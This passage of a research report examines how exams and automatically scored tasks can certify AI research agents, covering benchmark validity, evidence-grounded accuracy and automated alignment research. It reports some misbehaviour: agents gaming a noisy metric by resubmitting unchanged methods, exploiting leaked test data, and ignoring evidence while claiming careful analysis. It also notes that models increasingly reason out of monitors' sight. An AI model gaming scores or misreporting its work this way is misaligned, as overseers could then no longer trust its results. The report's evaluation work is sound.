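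Using another company's model may help less than one would hope. When Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading models from four providers for hypotheses in two natural sciences, the answers converged on similar ideas. Those ideas may have been good, but agreement between models is still weaker evidence than agreement between scientists who reached their views separately.

Because AI systems can be copied, examiners can give one copy thousands of questions and apply the result to every copy of the same version, whereas a human candidate has only a day or two. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* gave 16 ChatGPT models the same 45 cases ten times each, which would be impractical with 16 doctors. Examiners can therefore measure random errors much more precisely in AI systems than in people, but more questions of the same kind will not reveal errors in abilities the exam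 doesn't test.

### What benchmark papers report

Exam-style benchmarks could still support claims about AI if their designers showed what the scores measure. In a review by Bean and colleagues, 29 experts assessed papers on benchmarks presented at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the benchmarks had a definition of the ability they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition.

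Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what its name suggested. The standard was lenient, since an argument that the design better reflected what users want could count as evidence. Only 16% used statistical tests or reported uncertainty when comparing models, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. These shares are approximate because reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately. The review is also too early to cover the agent benchmarks of 2025 and 2026. Caban cites an analysis that found flawed tasks in seven of ten popular benchmarks from this newer group. A licensing board with no agreed definition of competent practice would have trouble defending its exam in court.

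### Exams as a way to rank models

Exams may rank AI systems well even if nobody can say exactly what they measure, and this is the best argument for using them. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how 48 of the benchmarks ranked them. Models that ranked high on one test of knowledge or reasoning tended to rank high on the others. Correlations between knowledge and reasoning tests were often as strong as those among tests with the same label, and the pattern held for models released before and after October 2024.

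One explanation is that a general ability accounts for most of the results. Studies using factor analysis, a method that looks for a few dimensions underlying many correlated scores, have found signs of such an ability since at least 2023. If so, a cheap exam can help a laboratory choose between two agents by identifying the stronger model, even for work the exam does not test. The assumption that untested abilities accompany tested ones would then partly hold.

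An exam can rank models correctly by research ability without showing that even the best one can do the job. Suppose three models score 70%, 80% and 90% on an exam and complete 2%, 4% and 6% of real research projects. The two rankings agree perfectly, yet the best model fails to complete 94% of the projects. A licence certifies that its holder has reached a certain level of competence, and a correlation between rankings can't establish that.

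Rankings are also less reliable among the leading models, the ones laboratories would consider certifying. The open models that Desai and colleagues tested range from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and tests consistently rank the largest above the smallest. Suppose an exam correlates at 0.8 with research performance across all models, and the standard deviation of the leading models' exam scores is a third of the whole group's. The range restriction formula then gives a correlation of about 0.41 among the leaders.

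How a benchmark scores answers also matters. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests), sharing a score format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a subject (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When Desai and colleagues separated only the tests in which another model grades free-form answers from the rest, sharing a subject no longer predicted similar rankings. Research produces long, free-form work that needs judging, so agreement among multiple-choice exams is weak evidence of how models would rank at research.

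Agreement between tests is even weaker for conduct. Models' rankings on tests of bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content often had little relation to their rankings on other tests, even those with the same label. Desai and colleagues caution that such concepts may have several distinct parts, so low agreement does not necessarily mean the tests are bad. Still, we can't assume that a model that ranks high in reasoning also ranks high in honesty.

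All 56 benchmarks pose single questions, with no tools or long projects. Roig's office tasks require tools and several steps, and Roig found that conventional benchmark rankings predicted success on them poorly. That evidence comes from a company promoting its own benchmark, and it leaves out most of the leading models of its time. Someone still has to measure how well exam rankings predict the work of today's research agents.

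## Whether a right answer shows reasoning from evidence

The leading AI models now score far above the usual pass mark on problems from doctoral qualifying exams. However, a high score does not show whether a model derived its correct answers from the evidence supplied or already knew them.

### Scores on doctoral and research-level questions

*PHYSICS* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,034 problems from physics qualifying exams, which typically have pass marks between 40% and 70%. One problem describes a spherical capacitor with a different insulating material in each half of its gap, and asks for the electric fields and the total capacitance. In the 2026 revision of the benchmark, GPT-6 Astra solved 90.4% of the 602 test problems without figures. A problem counted as solved only if every part was right. The best downloadable model, Qwen3.8-27B, solved 88.5%. Among older models,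 DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025, solved 61.5% of the same problems, and Qwen2.5-72B, from 2024, solved 24.8%.

Human examiners usually read the working as well as the final answer. Zhao and colleagues graded only final answers and cut 752 of 3,482 question parts because these asked for a proof, an explanation or a drawing. Stricter marking might not have changed the scores much. In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026), Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues at University College London marked full solutions by hand and gave zero for a correct value forced out of faulty steps. The best models of late 2025 still got nearly perfect marks, though on easier, undergraduate questions.

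AI models checked the answer key for the physics problems, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, which also sat the exam. The main audit corrected a reference answer in nearly a quarter of the problems. A model that helps correct the key gains marks whenever it repeats the same mistake in the exam. This gain was probably small, because DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 88.2% without having checked the key. The problems also come from public sources, and nobody has measured how many were in the models' training data.

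Private questions reduce that last worry. In *Performance of LLMs on Stochastic Modeling Operations Research Problems*, Kumar, Peng and colleagues (2025) used eight such questions from past qualifying exams at Columbia Business School, where the pass mark is 60%, and graded the answers by hand. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 95.75%, its o1 scored 94.5%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 84.6%. The models lost marks mostly for leaving out calculations or proof steps.

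These scores are now out of date, but the study also had the models write programs for six problems of decision-making under uncertainty, such as how much stock to order from a slow, cheap supplier and a fast, expensive one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the weakest of the three on the exam, did best, with nearly optimal solutions to five of the six. On the stock problem, o1 mishandled how orders arrive and build up, and its program produced absurd costs. With so few models, the change in ranking could be due to chance. Still, o1 made a basic modelling error when it had to build the model itself, despite scoring 94.5% on an exam in the same subject.

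Other question sets are meant to be harder than a qualifying exam. Humanity's Last Exam consists of multiple-choice and short-answer questions from subject experts, each with a known answer that is easy to check. Earlier in 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 55.5%, on the *Humanity's Last Exam* results page of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the exam in its index of model ability with a refined version of 1,000 questions, so later scores will not be comparable with this one. In mathematics, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives a score of 98% on the research-level problems in Tier 4 of FrontierMath.

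These results could support a certificate that a model solves self-contained problems with known answers, in physics at a level above what departments require of doctoral students. This ability is useful because research is full of such problems. But the certificate would describe the model's average performance and be less informative about any one answer. Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams*, gave four models from 2025 the same 433 engineering questions in Persian and in English. Each model's total score was nearly the same in both languages, with GPT-5 highest at 79.9%. Yet each model got between 14% and 20% of the questions right in one language and wrong in the other. Some of those differences may be ordinary variation between runs, since the models answered each version only once.

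An exam problem also gives the examinee all the information needed to solve it, and that information is normally true. Research data can contradict what the investigator expects, and an exam score does not show how a model responds when they do.

### Changing the data and asking again

In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) tested whether a right answer shows reasoning from evidence. They edited the data behind a question and ran the same agent again. They used BAISBench, a benchmark whose questions come from the conclusions of published single-cell studies, which measure how active each gene is in each of thousands of cells. The agent receives a multiple-choice question, some background and the data files, writes code to analyse the data, and chooses an answer.

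For each question, Zhang and Li decided in advance which statistic would identify the option the data support. They then made three new versions of the files. The first changes only irrelevant details, such as the order of the cells. The second removes the evidence for the correct answer, and the third reverses it, so that the data support a different option. They recalculated the statistic on every file to confirm that each edit had worked.

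The researchers also had to hide the edits from the agents. During development, one agent found an old file name inside a compressed file and worked out from it that two genes had been swapped. After that, the researchers ran every file, including the originals, through the same program to remove such clues. The agents worked in a fresh folder each time, without web access, and received the same instructions for every version.

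The main measure is evidence-grounded accuracy, the share of answers that are correct and also respond properly when the evidence is removed or reversed. Let $E$ be the original data, $E_{\text{rem}}$ the data with the evidence removed and $E_{\text{rev}}$ the data with it reversed. Write $a(\cdot)$ for the agent's answer, $c$ for the official answer and $c'$ for the option that the reversed data support. Then

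$$\text{EGA} = \Pr\Big[a(E)=c \;\text{ and }\; \big(a(E_{\text{rem}})\neq a(E)\ \text{or the agent flags}\ E_{\text{rem}}\big) \;\text{ and }\; a(E_{\text{rev}})=c'\Big].$$

To count as reasoning from evidence, an agent must answer correctly on the original data and switch to the newly supported option when the evidence is reversed. When the evidence is missing, it must either change its answer or say that the data do not support one. The control is an edited version that preserves the evidence. The Claude agents gave the same answer on it 98% of the time, as often as when they reran the original, so the editing itself did not affect their answers.

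### One question about a gene

One question asks which gene researchers used to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The options are PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7. The statistic is each gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average in all other cells. In the original data, this difference is highest for PECAM1, the official answer.

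Zhang and Li deleted PECAM1 from the files to remove the evidence. To reverse the evidence instead, they swapped the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell, so that PAX7 appeared to mark the endothelial cells.

The researchers made 16 runs on each version, using five models and three scaffolds. All 16 runs chose PECAM1 on the original data, which the benchmark scores as 100%. All 16 also chose PECAM1 after the researchers deleted it from the data. Claude Opus 5.5 noticed that the gene was missing and picked it anyway as "the only option left". Only the three runs with Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older model, reported that the question could not be answered from the data. When the researchers swapped the values, those three runs and two with GPT-5.6-Terra switched to PAX7, and the other 11 kept PECAM1. Three runs out of 16 therefore met all the conditions, for an evidence-grounded accuracy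 of 19%.

The other 13 runs may have done nothing wrong. PECAM1 is a well-known marker of endothelial cells, and PAX7 is a marker of muscle stem cells, so a biologist who saw the swapped data might well suspect a labelling error. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a file has these two genes swapped, and a 1 in 100,000 chance that biologists are wrong about PECAM1 in this tissue, the labelling error is 100 times more likely. The question also asks which gene the researchers used, and editing the data doesn't change that.

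Zhang and Li accept that a scientist might reasonably distrust such data, but most of the runs that kept the official answer never mentioned a conflict. When the reversal was less surprising, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, agents followed it only slightly more often (67% of the time, compared with 61% for all reversals). The gene question is therefore a good test of whether an agent's answer depended on the data, even though it is a poor test of what the agent ought to answer.

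### Results on 18 questions

The table gives the results on all 18 single-cell questions for the five models run with their developers' own scaffolds.

| Model | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed reversed evidence | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
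| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

The three Claude models averaged 95% accuracy with the data and 83% without it, so the data added only 12 points. Their evidence-grounded accuracy averaged 41%. Haiku had the lowest accuracy and the highest evidence-grounded accuracy, although part of its lead came from changing its answer, without saying why, when the evidence was removed.

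The measure behind the 41% figure is harsh on agents that use the data to rule out three of the four genes and then choose the one missing from the data. It counts this as a failure unless the agent also reports the gap, and about a fifth of the correct runs fit this pattern. On a stricter version, which requires an explicit statement that the data cannot decide, every agent scores between 17% and 28%. On a more lenient measure, the Claude agents followed reversed evidence 61% of the time. All these figures are far below 95%.

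The exam format causes some of the failures. With the evidence removed, the Claude agents said in 35% of runs that the data could not settle the question, but in most of those runs they still gave the official answer because they had to choose something. Zhang and Li added an option for insufficient data. Credit for the official answer on the files with the evidence removed fell from 77% to 31%, and no agent chose the new option when the data were intact. The option lowered credit much less on files with reversed evidence, where the data do support an answer.

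In the most informative experiment, the researchers replaced every gene name in ten questions with a meaningless code, in both the data and the text. The Claude agents' accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing, but with data it only fell from 94% to 91%, so they could do the analysis. They followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%, and their evidence-grounded accuracy rose from 39% to 69%. Hiding the names also removes other clues, but the most likely explanation is that with the names visible, the agents were able to read the data but let what they already knew override it.

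Even in real research, where nobody knows the answer yet, an agent can give right answers without reasoning from evidence. Scientists usually have a strong expectation before they run an experiment, and a model trained on their papers will tend to share it. An agent that reports the expected result regardless of the measurements would be right most of the time, but it would miss the unexpected findings, which most need reporting.

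An agent can also follow the evidence and still give a wrong answer. In four genetics problems with synthetic data, where there was little to remember, the agents often responded correctly to a change but got the size of the effect wrong. On one problem, Opus estimated a difference of 1.87 when the true value was 2.40. After Zhang and Li swapped the two groups, which made the true value −2.40, it estimated −1.87. Opus scored zero both times, even though its answer had followed the swap exactly.

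### Why one run cannot settle the matter

Zhang and Li also prove that no grader can tell from a single run whether an answer depends on the evidence. For any run on the original data, two agents could produce the same complete record, including every command, every output and the final answer, but respond differently when the data are reversed. One switches to the newly supported option, while the other keeps its old answer. A grader that sees only the original run must give both agents the same score, even though only the first agent's answer depends on the evidence.

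The proof also applies to a human candidate's exam script. A record may still contain clues, but they cannot be conclusive. The same argument holds for any fixed set of edited files, because two agents could behave identically on all of them and differ on the next one. Testing with edited data is therefore a kind of sampling. It can show how often an agent follows evidence on questions like the ones tested, but cannot guarantee that it always will.

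How useful an agent's record is to a grader depends on the grader's instructions. Zhang and Li gave a second AI model the agents' records and the official answers, without saying that some of the data had changed. In pairs where one run followed reversed evidence and the other did not, this judge scored the first run higher only about 12% of the time. The figure rose to about 83% when they told the judge that matching the official answer was not enough and that the agent's own analysis had to support its conclusion.

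Each agent also had to state whether the data supported its answer. Agents claimed full support in 84% of the runs where they followed the reversed evidence, but in only 13% of the runs where they kept the old answer. Scoring this statement along with the answer would let a benchmark catch many of the failures with almost no extra work.

### What 18 questions can support

The 18 questions come from 13 studies in one field, and they are not typical even of their own benchmark. Of its 193 questions, only 22 could be decided by a single statistic, and Zhang and Li dropped four of those because the original data did not support the official answer. (If nearly a fifth of the other official answers have the same problem, an agent that follows the data will sometimes lose marks for it.)

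The study used few questions, and repeating each one three times does little to offset that. The 95% interval for how often Opus followed reversed evidence runs from 39% to 80%, and Haiku's runs from 52% to 91%, so the ranking of the models could easily change with a different set of questions. The tasks were also short. The Claude agents took a median of 30 seconds on the original data, and they might check more carefully in a project lasting days. The study is strong evidence that high accuracy can coexist with weak use of evidence, but it does not establish that the 41% figure applies to research in general.

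### Reasoning in 25,000 runs

A much larger study, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), examined how agents reason as they work, using more than 25,000 runs in eight scientific domains. Bisht and colleagues cite it for the finding that the model matters far more than the scaffold. The tasks ranged from set procedures, such as simulating molecules, to investigations in which the agent had to form and test hypotheses. One investigation required the agent to identify the metal ions in a simulated solution by adding reagents and doing flame tests, with only a limited amount of sample.

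The agents came close to full marks on the set procedures when they had guidance. But even the best agent scored below 60% on the broadest versions of two of the investigations, identifying ions and working out the structure of an unknown molecule.

To study the reasoning, the researchers labelled the steps in a sample of runs as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, changes of belief or commitments to a conclusion. They linked the steps that depended on each other and searched the resulting graphs for patterns. In 68% of the runs, the agent gathered evidence that it then didn't use, and in 53% it stated a hypothesis that it never tested. The agent changed its belief in response to contrary evidence in only 26% of the runs, and ran several independent tests of one hypothesis in only 7%.

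Some agents disregarded evidence they already had. One retrieved a list of 20 candidate molecules that included the right one, but guessed without consulting the list. Another proposed a molecule that should have produced a signal from six hydrogen atoms, noted that the measured signal came from three, and submitted the molecule anyway.

The 68% is the share of runs in which an agent ignored evidence at least once, not the share of evidence that agents ignored. The 26% is hard to judge without knowing how often revision was called for, because an agent whose first hypothesis is correct has nothing to revise. Ríos-García and colleagues give no comparable rates for human scientists, who also leave some results unused.

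Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the labelling and was also one of the three models tested, along with GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B. In a check of 25 runs, its labels agreed with those of human experts 95.7% of the time, slightly more than the experts agreed with each other (92.6%). This agreement is reassuring about the labels, but less so about whether the patterns built from them capture good scientific reasoning. All three models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the rates are a baseline and may not describe current agents.

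### Success on every attempt

Ríos-García and colleagues also measured the chance that an agent succeeds on every one of several attempts at the same problem. In two domains, identifying ions and identifying molecules, this chance fell below 5% within four to six attempts. Some decline is inevitable, because an agent with a 55% chance on each attempt has only a 5% chance of succeeding five times in a row ($0.55^5 \approx 0.05$). But if an agent always solved some problems and always failed the others, the chance would level off at the share it always solved. It fell almost to zero, so the agents could dependably solve hardly any of the problems in these two domains.

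Giving an agent the first steps of an earlier successful run helped with these investigations only when those steps made up nearly the whole solution. On the set procedures, one or two good steps were often enough.

Current models are more consistent, at least on easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on simple tasks such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to answer all four questions in a closely related family correctly. If each answer independently had a 97% chance of being right, all four would be right 88.5% of the time. That is close to the observed figure, so the failures seem to be scattered over many questions instead of confined to a few hard ones, which makes them harder for a user to anticipate.

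### Whether the reasoning has to look scientific

Ríos-García's team could study only what the agents wrote down. Zhang and Li cite research showing that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it produced its answer. An agent may use evidence without mentioning it, or settle on an answer from memory and then describe a careful analysis. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which makes the written record less complete.

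Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the way these agents work cannot justify the knowledge they produce. One reply is that a result can be sound even if the process behind it looks nothing like human reasoning. This is clearly right in mathematics, where a computer-checked proof, such as those in the work on the Navier–Stokes problem that Kelly and colleagues mention, is valid however the model found it. Outside mathematics, Ríos-García and colleagues' own figures give the reply some support. Much of the evidence that agents left unused may not have mattered, since they left evidence unused most often in the set procedures (82% of runs), where they did best, and less often in the investigations (60%), where they did worst.

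The reply is weaker for experiments, because no program can check whether a conclusion about cells or batteries is true. A reader has to rely on the agent's conclusion being one that would have changed if the measurements had been different. Evidence-grounded accuracy tests for this without putting conditions on how the agent reasons. A certificate based on it could include, for example, the finding that the Claude agents followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs on ten questions when Zhang and Li hid the gene names. This claim is narrow, but it provides some evidence about whether the agents used the data, which a score of 95% on the original questions does not.

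## Research tasks with an automatic score

Besides reading a finished dataset correctly, a researcher has to write the analysis, get it running, find out why it fails and improve it. Researchers test these skills in AI agents with scored research tasks, in which a program grades the results on a fixed metric.

The agent usually starts from a working but weak solution, such as a program that predicts protein structures badly. The agent has limited time and computing power, and a metric, such as the prediction error on hidden data, determines its score. The designers compare that score with that of an expert's solution. Like the bar exam's performance test, these tasks are work samples, but they can last 12 hours instead of 90 minutes.

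### RE-Bench and the comparison with people

In 2024 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an influential early set of automatically scored research tasks. *RE-Bench*, by Wijk, Lin and colleagues, contains seven machine-learning tasks, one of which is to make a piece of code run faster on a graphics processor (GPU). It includes 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts, who had the same starting solutions and hardware as the agents. The tasks were hard but feasible, as experts scored above zero in 82% of attempts and matched or beat the designers' reference solution in 24%.

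With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents ran on o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are long obsolete, so the study is now more useful for its method than for its result.

The time budgets were totals across several attempts, and only the best attempt counted. This suited the agents because they produced new solutions more than ten times as fast as people. Most of these solutions scored close to zero, but occasionally one was excellent. Both models beat all nine experts who tried to speed up the GPU code.

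If an agent succeeds on one run in ten, there is an 81% chance that at least one of 16 independent runs succeeds. Counting only the best run is fair when a program can recognise it, because a user with the same program could also pick it out. In research without such a program, a person has to find the one or two good runs among the 16, so an automatic score replaces some of the judgment the agent would otherwise need.

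### The Research Entrance Exam

Xuan's Research Entrance Exam extends this format well beyond machine learning. Its 100 problems come from active research in 23 domains across five broad areas, and specialists reviewed each one. An agent has up to 12 hours to improve a working starter solution. The two best of the four agents tested, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, beat expert solutions on 86% and 81% of problems, respectively. They did so in all five areas, on average within the first two hours.

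With 100 problems, the 95% interval for the 86% runs from about 78% to 91%. The gap between the two leaders could be due to chance. Even if Claude won on every problem that GPT-6.1 Sol won, they would differ on only five problems, and a standard test on those five gives p = 0.06.

The exam compares agents with established solutions, not with experts who had the same 12 hours and score to aim at. Scientists usually publish a method to show that an idea works, and many could probably improve their own result if they spent a day tuning it to one dataset. The 86% is therefore good evidence that Claude can improve on existing solutions, but weaker evidence that it is a better researcher than the people who wrote them.

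The agents' best solutions mostly adapted or combined methods already established in the field. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) found much the same with four earlier agents on 25 scientific tasks. Those agents relied on a shared set of machine-learning engineering techniques and seldom tried anything specific to the scientific problem. A certificate based on these results should therefore not state that the agent can invent new methods. Plenty of good human research also recombines known methods, though, and a laboratory that needs a more accurate model may not care how original it is.

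### Putting different metrics on one scale

One problem may measure error in degrees and another in seconds, so a benchmark needs a common scale. A simple choice is the share of the distance from the starting solution to the expert solution that the agent covers:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{start}}{\text{expert} - \text{start}}.$$

Suppose the starting program has an error of 20%, the expert's program 10% and the agent's 8%. The agent's score is $(8-20)/(10-20) = 1.2$. An agent that made no improvement would score 0, and one that equalled the expert would score 1.

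The score depends heavily on which end points are chosen. If the top of the scale is a perfect result instead of the expert's, the same agent scores only 0.6. AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 machine-learning tasks, puts the best published result at the top and the worst result from any tested agent at the bottom, according to *AI Research Preference Models* (2026). The benchmark also uses a logarithm, so gains close to perfection count for more. If the best published error is 10% and the worst agent's is 40%, an agent with an error of 15% scores about 0.7. If another agent then has an error of 80%, the first agent's score rises to about 0.8, although its work hasn't changed.

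Percentage improvements have a similar problem because they depend on whether the benchmark records accuracy or errors. Raising accuracy from 90% to 95% is a 5.6% improvement, but the same change cuts the error rate from 10% to 5%, a 50% improvement.

The expert's result should also come from the same data and hardware as the agent's. *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems* (2026) describes 12 problems in particle physics, astrophysics and neuroscience. For each problem, the designers ran a simple baseline and a published method themselves instead of copying figures from papers. At least one model's average score beat the published method's score on seven of the 12.

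### How much the expert solution matters

Pass rates vary widely with the standard an agent has to beat. For *FrontierCS 2* (2026), researchers at Berkeley took 48 published computer science papers and deleted the code for each paper's main contribution. An agent has five hours, without internet access, to write better code than the original. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests*, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 passed 28 of the tasks (58%) and GPT-6 Astra passed 22.

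Meta's Mini-Frontier-Lab has 29 tasks drawn from the work of a language-model laboratory, from training a model from scratch to running the finished assistant. *Meta Hands AI Agents the Keys to an AI Lab* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best agent, Claude Fable 5.2, reached the expert standard in 3.4% of its attempts.

Leading agents thus beat experts 86%, 58% or 3.4% of the time, depending on the test. The tests differ in subject and time limit, but much of the gap probably comes from how good the expert solutions are and how much room they leave for improvement. None of these standards can serve as a cut score until someone shows that a competent researcher should be able to beat the chosen solution.

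Agents' success also depends on the scientific field. *NatureBench* (2026) uses tasks from papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Agents matched the published result on 60.0% of tasks in relational reasoning, but on only 17.9% in biomedical modelling. All ten agents struggled in roughly the same fields, so choosing a different agent would not have removed these differences.

The scaffold also affects the score, at least on some tasks. On *DeltaML-Bench* (2026), which asks agents to improve published machine-learning results, changing the scaffold raised GPT-5's success rate from 9.4% to 33.9%. The analysis that Bisht and colleagues cite, in which scaffolds explained only 1.5% of the variation in success, evidently doesn't hold everywhere. A certificate should therefore name the scaffold as well as the model.

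### Automated alignment researchers

Some of the strongest results come from alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known failures of small open models to mitigate. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and obeying harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak.

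Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared survey of the literature, proposed a training method and submitted its code to another model for approval. It then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, saw the score and tried again. The agents could also read and build on each other's results.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed, then combined these shares with a geometric mean. A method that closed 50%, 40% and 2% of the gaps would score 16%, compared with 31% under an ordinary average. A method scored zero if even one benchmark showed no improvement or if it significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

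The agents' scores rose on all ten failures. The top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. This makes the result much more convincing, because an agent can't tune its method to a benchmark it doesn't know about. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times the size of the originals.

When agents optimised only one benchmark, their improvements did not generalise, so part of the credit belongs to the people who chose several measures of each failure.

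Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced AI safety researchers for ideas. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they produced 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The study acknowledges that the comparison was uneven. The agents tried about 150 methods per failure and learned from the scores, while the researchers submitted about four ideas per failure and never saw a result. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also inflates the top score. If all 150 methods were equally good and the noise followed a normal curve, the highest score would be too high by about 2.6 standard deviations of the noise. The geometric mean also put untested ideas at a disadvantage, because a single benchmark that fails to improve can reduce the whole score to zero. On three of the seven failures,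 no human idea that preserved the model's general abilities scored above zero.

In another 30 runs, agents given a human idea as a starting point did about as well as agents that chose their own. This suggests that the starting idea mattered less than the chance to try, measure and revise. The study is strong evidence that agents can improve a measurable result through experiments, but it doesn't show that they have better ideas than experienced researchers.

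Monitoring found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent recognized that the metric was noisy and resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping that random variation would raise its score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". None of the 39 became a reported result.

### When agents must choose the metric

In FrontierML, a test from the startup Synthetic Sciences, the agent sees no score while it works. It has 12 hours, powerful GPUs and an open problem in machine learning, such as training a language model without backpropagation, the standard method. It must decide how to measure its progress and how far to trust those measurements. At the end, the designers grade the agent's model or method on a hidden evaluation.

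Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that none of five leading models reached the high-performance level on any of the 25 problems. Claude Fable 5.2 did best, with an average normalised score of 0.523, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. By contrast, Opus 5.5 scored 86% on the Research Entrance Exam.

FrontierML's problems may be harder and its top level more demanding, so the missing metric may not explain the whole difference. Radar Digital gives no human scores for comparison. A better experiment would give agents the same problems twice, once with the official score visible and once without. The drop in performance would measure how much they depend on a metric supplied by someone else. Synthetic Sciences has released 15 of the problems with full records of the agents' work, so outside researchers can at least check whether agents chose poor measures or chose good ones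 and failed to improve their scores on them.

### Realistic tasks with unreliable scores

Realistic tasks do not guarantee accurate scores. In CORE-Bench Hard, an agent receives the code from a published study and must get it running and report the results, a common research chore. The technology site Aigazine reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78% with the automatic grader but 95% after researchers inspected its work by hand. The grader's 17-point error was about as large as the gap between Opus 4.5 and the next model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 62%.

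PaperBench also tests whether agents can reproduce published research, but they have to write the code themselves. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), the best agent tested in early 2025 scored 21%. On a subset of the tasks, the best agent score was 27%, compared with 41% for people. Opus 4.5 is a newer model, so some of the difference between 21% and 95% reflects progress. But running someone's code is also a very different task from rebuilding it from a written description, even though both can be described as reproducing published research.

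ReplicationBench also tests this skill and uses a program to grade its 90 tasks (*Messier*, 2026). If an agent scores low, someone has to read its work to find out whether the agent or the grader was wrong.

### Decisions that people make before the task begins

A strong result on these tests supports a useful claim, for example that a named agent can usually improve on established solutions in certain fields when it has working code, a fixed metric and 12 hours. This is evidence of real execution, which no exam question provides. Some important research already relies on an automatic score. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point to FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which use a language model to propose programs and an automatic test to select which to keep. FunSearch produced new mathematics with this method.

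In most research, someone must first decide what to improve. Bisht and colleagues give the example of solid electrolytes for batteries. An agent can search for materials that conduct ions well, but a scientist has to judge whether conductivity is the main obstacle, or whether stability or ease of manufacture matters more. They also warn of the "McNamara fallacy", in which people measure what is easy to measure and treat everything else as unimportant. Scored tasks are vulnerable to this because designers can only include problems that have a metric. *rTaste* (2026) notes that even in newer benchmarks that use unpublished research problems, the agent usually receives the problem instead of choosing it.

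A fixed metric can also penalise good judgement. Suppose an agent discovers that the hidden test data contain near-copies of the training data, so a program can score well by memorising. If the agent reports the flaw and builds a program that works on new data, as a careful scientist would, it could score lower than an agent that exploits the copies. *DeltaML-Bench* found cases of agents exploiting such weaknesses under one type of scaffold but none under another.

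An agent also doesn't have to decide whether its result answers a scientific question. In the earlier example, a laboratory asks whether a battery electrolyte wears out faster in the cold. An agent could earn a high score by building a model that predicts battery wear accurately. But if the cells in the cold were also charged faster, the model might predict their wear perfectly without showing whether temperature affected it. The laboratory would still need someone to notice this and run a different experiment.

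Physics provides some evidence that these omissions matter. In *TheoPhysEval*, Raju (2026) tested agents on 50 unpublished problems, most of which would take a world expert up to a day. GPT-6 Astra got 98% of the final answers right, yet Raju observes that agents have not led any breakthroughs in theoretical physics. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) covers much more of the research process, with 56 tasks that require agents to review the literature, plan and carry out a study, and write it up. No agent passed more than 46 of its 168 attempts (27%). The researchers read the agents' work and found that the main weaknesses were loose reasoning and a lack of expert intuition, rather than gaps in knowledge or errors in execution.

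## Open research questions judged by experts

People had to read the agents' physics papers to find those weaknesses, because no program can score open-ended research. The investigator must decide what to test, what would count as an answer and when to change course. The grader has no reference answer, since nobody has answered the question. Two good papers on the same question may also use different methods and reach different conclusions, so the grader has to judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion and whether the conclusion matters.

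Researchers have submitted agents' papers to ordinary peer review, asked scientists who had already studied the same question to grade them, and checked them against conditions a scientist wrote beforehand.

### Blind peer review

In blind peer review, researchers recommend whether to publish a paper without knowing who wrote it. Scientists judge each other's work this way, so it is a natural test for an agent.

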